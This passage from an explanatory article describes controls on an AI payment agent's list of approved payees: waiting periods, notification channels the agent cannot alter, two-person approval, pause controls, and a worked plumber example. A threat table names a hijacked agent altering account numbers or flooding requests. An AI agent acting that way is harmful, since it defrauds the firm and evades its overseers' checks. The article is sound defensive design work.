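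A waiting period helps only if someone hears about the new entry and looks at it before the time runs out, so the software should notify people through a channel that the agent can't read or delete from. The exchanges give no figures with their rules for how much theft the delays prevent.

After the wait, the entry may get very little attention. Gemini doesn't manually review each withdrawal to an active address, and most allowlists work the same way, so the initial check has to be good enough for every later payment.

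Long delays also cause problems. If adding a supplier takes a week, people may add every company they might need. Someone may also ask for an exception for an urgent payment, and fraudsters often claim urgency. The firm could allow an exception only if a person makes the payment without using the agent, so that the agent's list doesn't change.

A stricter design forbids additions while the agent is working. Cobo, which also offers wallets for agents, fixes the list of recipients when the owner activates the agent's instructions. This suits an agent that pays the same employees every month, but it would be awkward for one that handles new suppliers, because the owner would have to issue new instructions each time. If the owner leaves the list unset, however, Cobo permits payments to any address, subject to the wallet's other limits.

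An owner also needs a quick way to stop the agent if something looks wrong. In November 2026, Coinbase introduced controls that let users set limits for trading agents, choose which products they trade, and pause or stop them. Pausing an agent is safer than editing its list in a hurry because it blocks every entry at once, so nobody has to work out which one is bad.

### A request for a new supplier

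Suppose the small firm's heating breaks down and the office manager calls a plumber. On Monday, the plumber emails an invoice for $640. The plumber isn't on the office agent's payee list, so the enforcement point blocks the payment.

1. **The agent asks.** It looks up the plumber's registration number on the tax authority's site and sends a request to the program that keeps the list. The request contains the plumber's name, the account number and the invoice. The agent can't edit the list or the program's settings.
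2. **The program shows the bookkeeper the exact entry.** The card on the bookkeeper's phone gives the full account number, marks the payee as new and limits payments to $640. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. **The bookkeeper checks the facts.** The office manager confirms that the plumber did the work and supplies the phone number that the manager used to book it. The bookkeeper calls that number, asks the plumber to read out the whole account number, compares every digit and approves the entry with a passkey.
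4. **The owner approves it too.** The owner sees the same card, asks the office manager about the job directly and uses a different passkey. If the owner doesn't respond within 24 hours, the request lapses.
5. **The entry waits two days.** The program notifies the bookkeeper and the owner, and either can cancel the entry at once. The agent keeps paying the paper merchant and the cleaning company as usual.
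6. **The entry takes effect.** The agent asks to pay the invoice again, and the enforcement point permits it.

Different steps protect the firm against different problems.

| What could go wrong | What protects the firm |
|---|---|
| The invoice is fake and nobody called a plumber | The office manager doesn't recognise the job |
| The plumber is real, but someone has changed the account number on the invoice | The plumber reads out a different number |
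| A hijacked agent changes the number after the approvals | The program adds only the entry that both people approved |
| A hijacked agent sends dozens of requests | The program accepts one at a time and stops after three refusals |
| A thief gets hold of the bookkeeper's unlocked phone | The owner also has to approve |
| The plumber charges too much for the work | The limit prevents further payments, but someone has to question the bill |

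The bookkeeper and the owner might spend 15 minutes on this between them, which is manageable for a firm that rarely takes on a supplier. A company that adds 50 suppliers a week would spend more than 12 hours a week, and might reasonably require the owner's approval only for larger limits. It should still phone every supplier, because none of the other steps would catch a changed account number on a genuine invoice.

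If the plumber can't wait for the entry to take effect, the owner can pay the bill through the bank's website after the same phone call, then cancel the request. If the firm waits, the bookkeeper can delete the entry once the agent has paid, without asking anyone.
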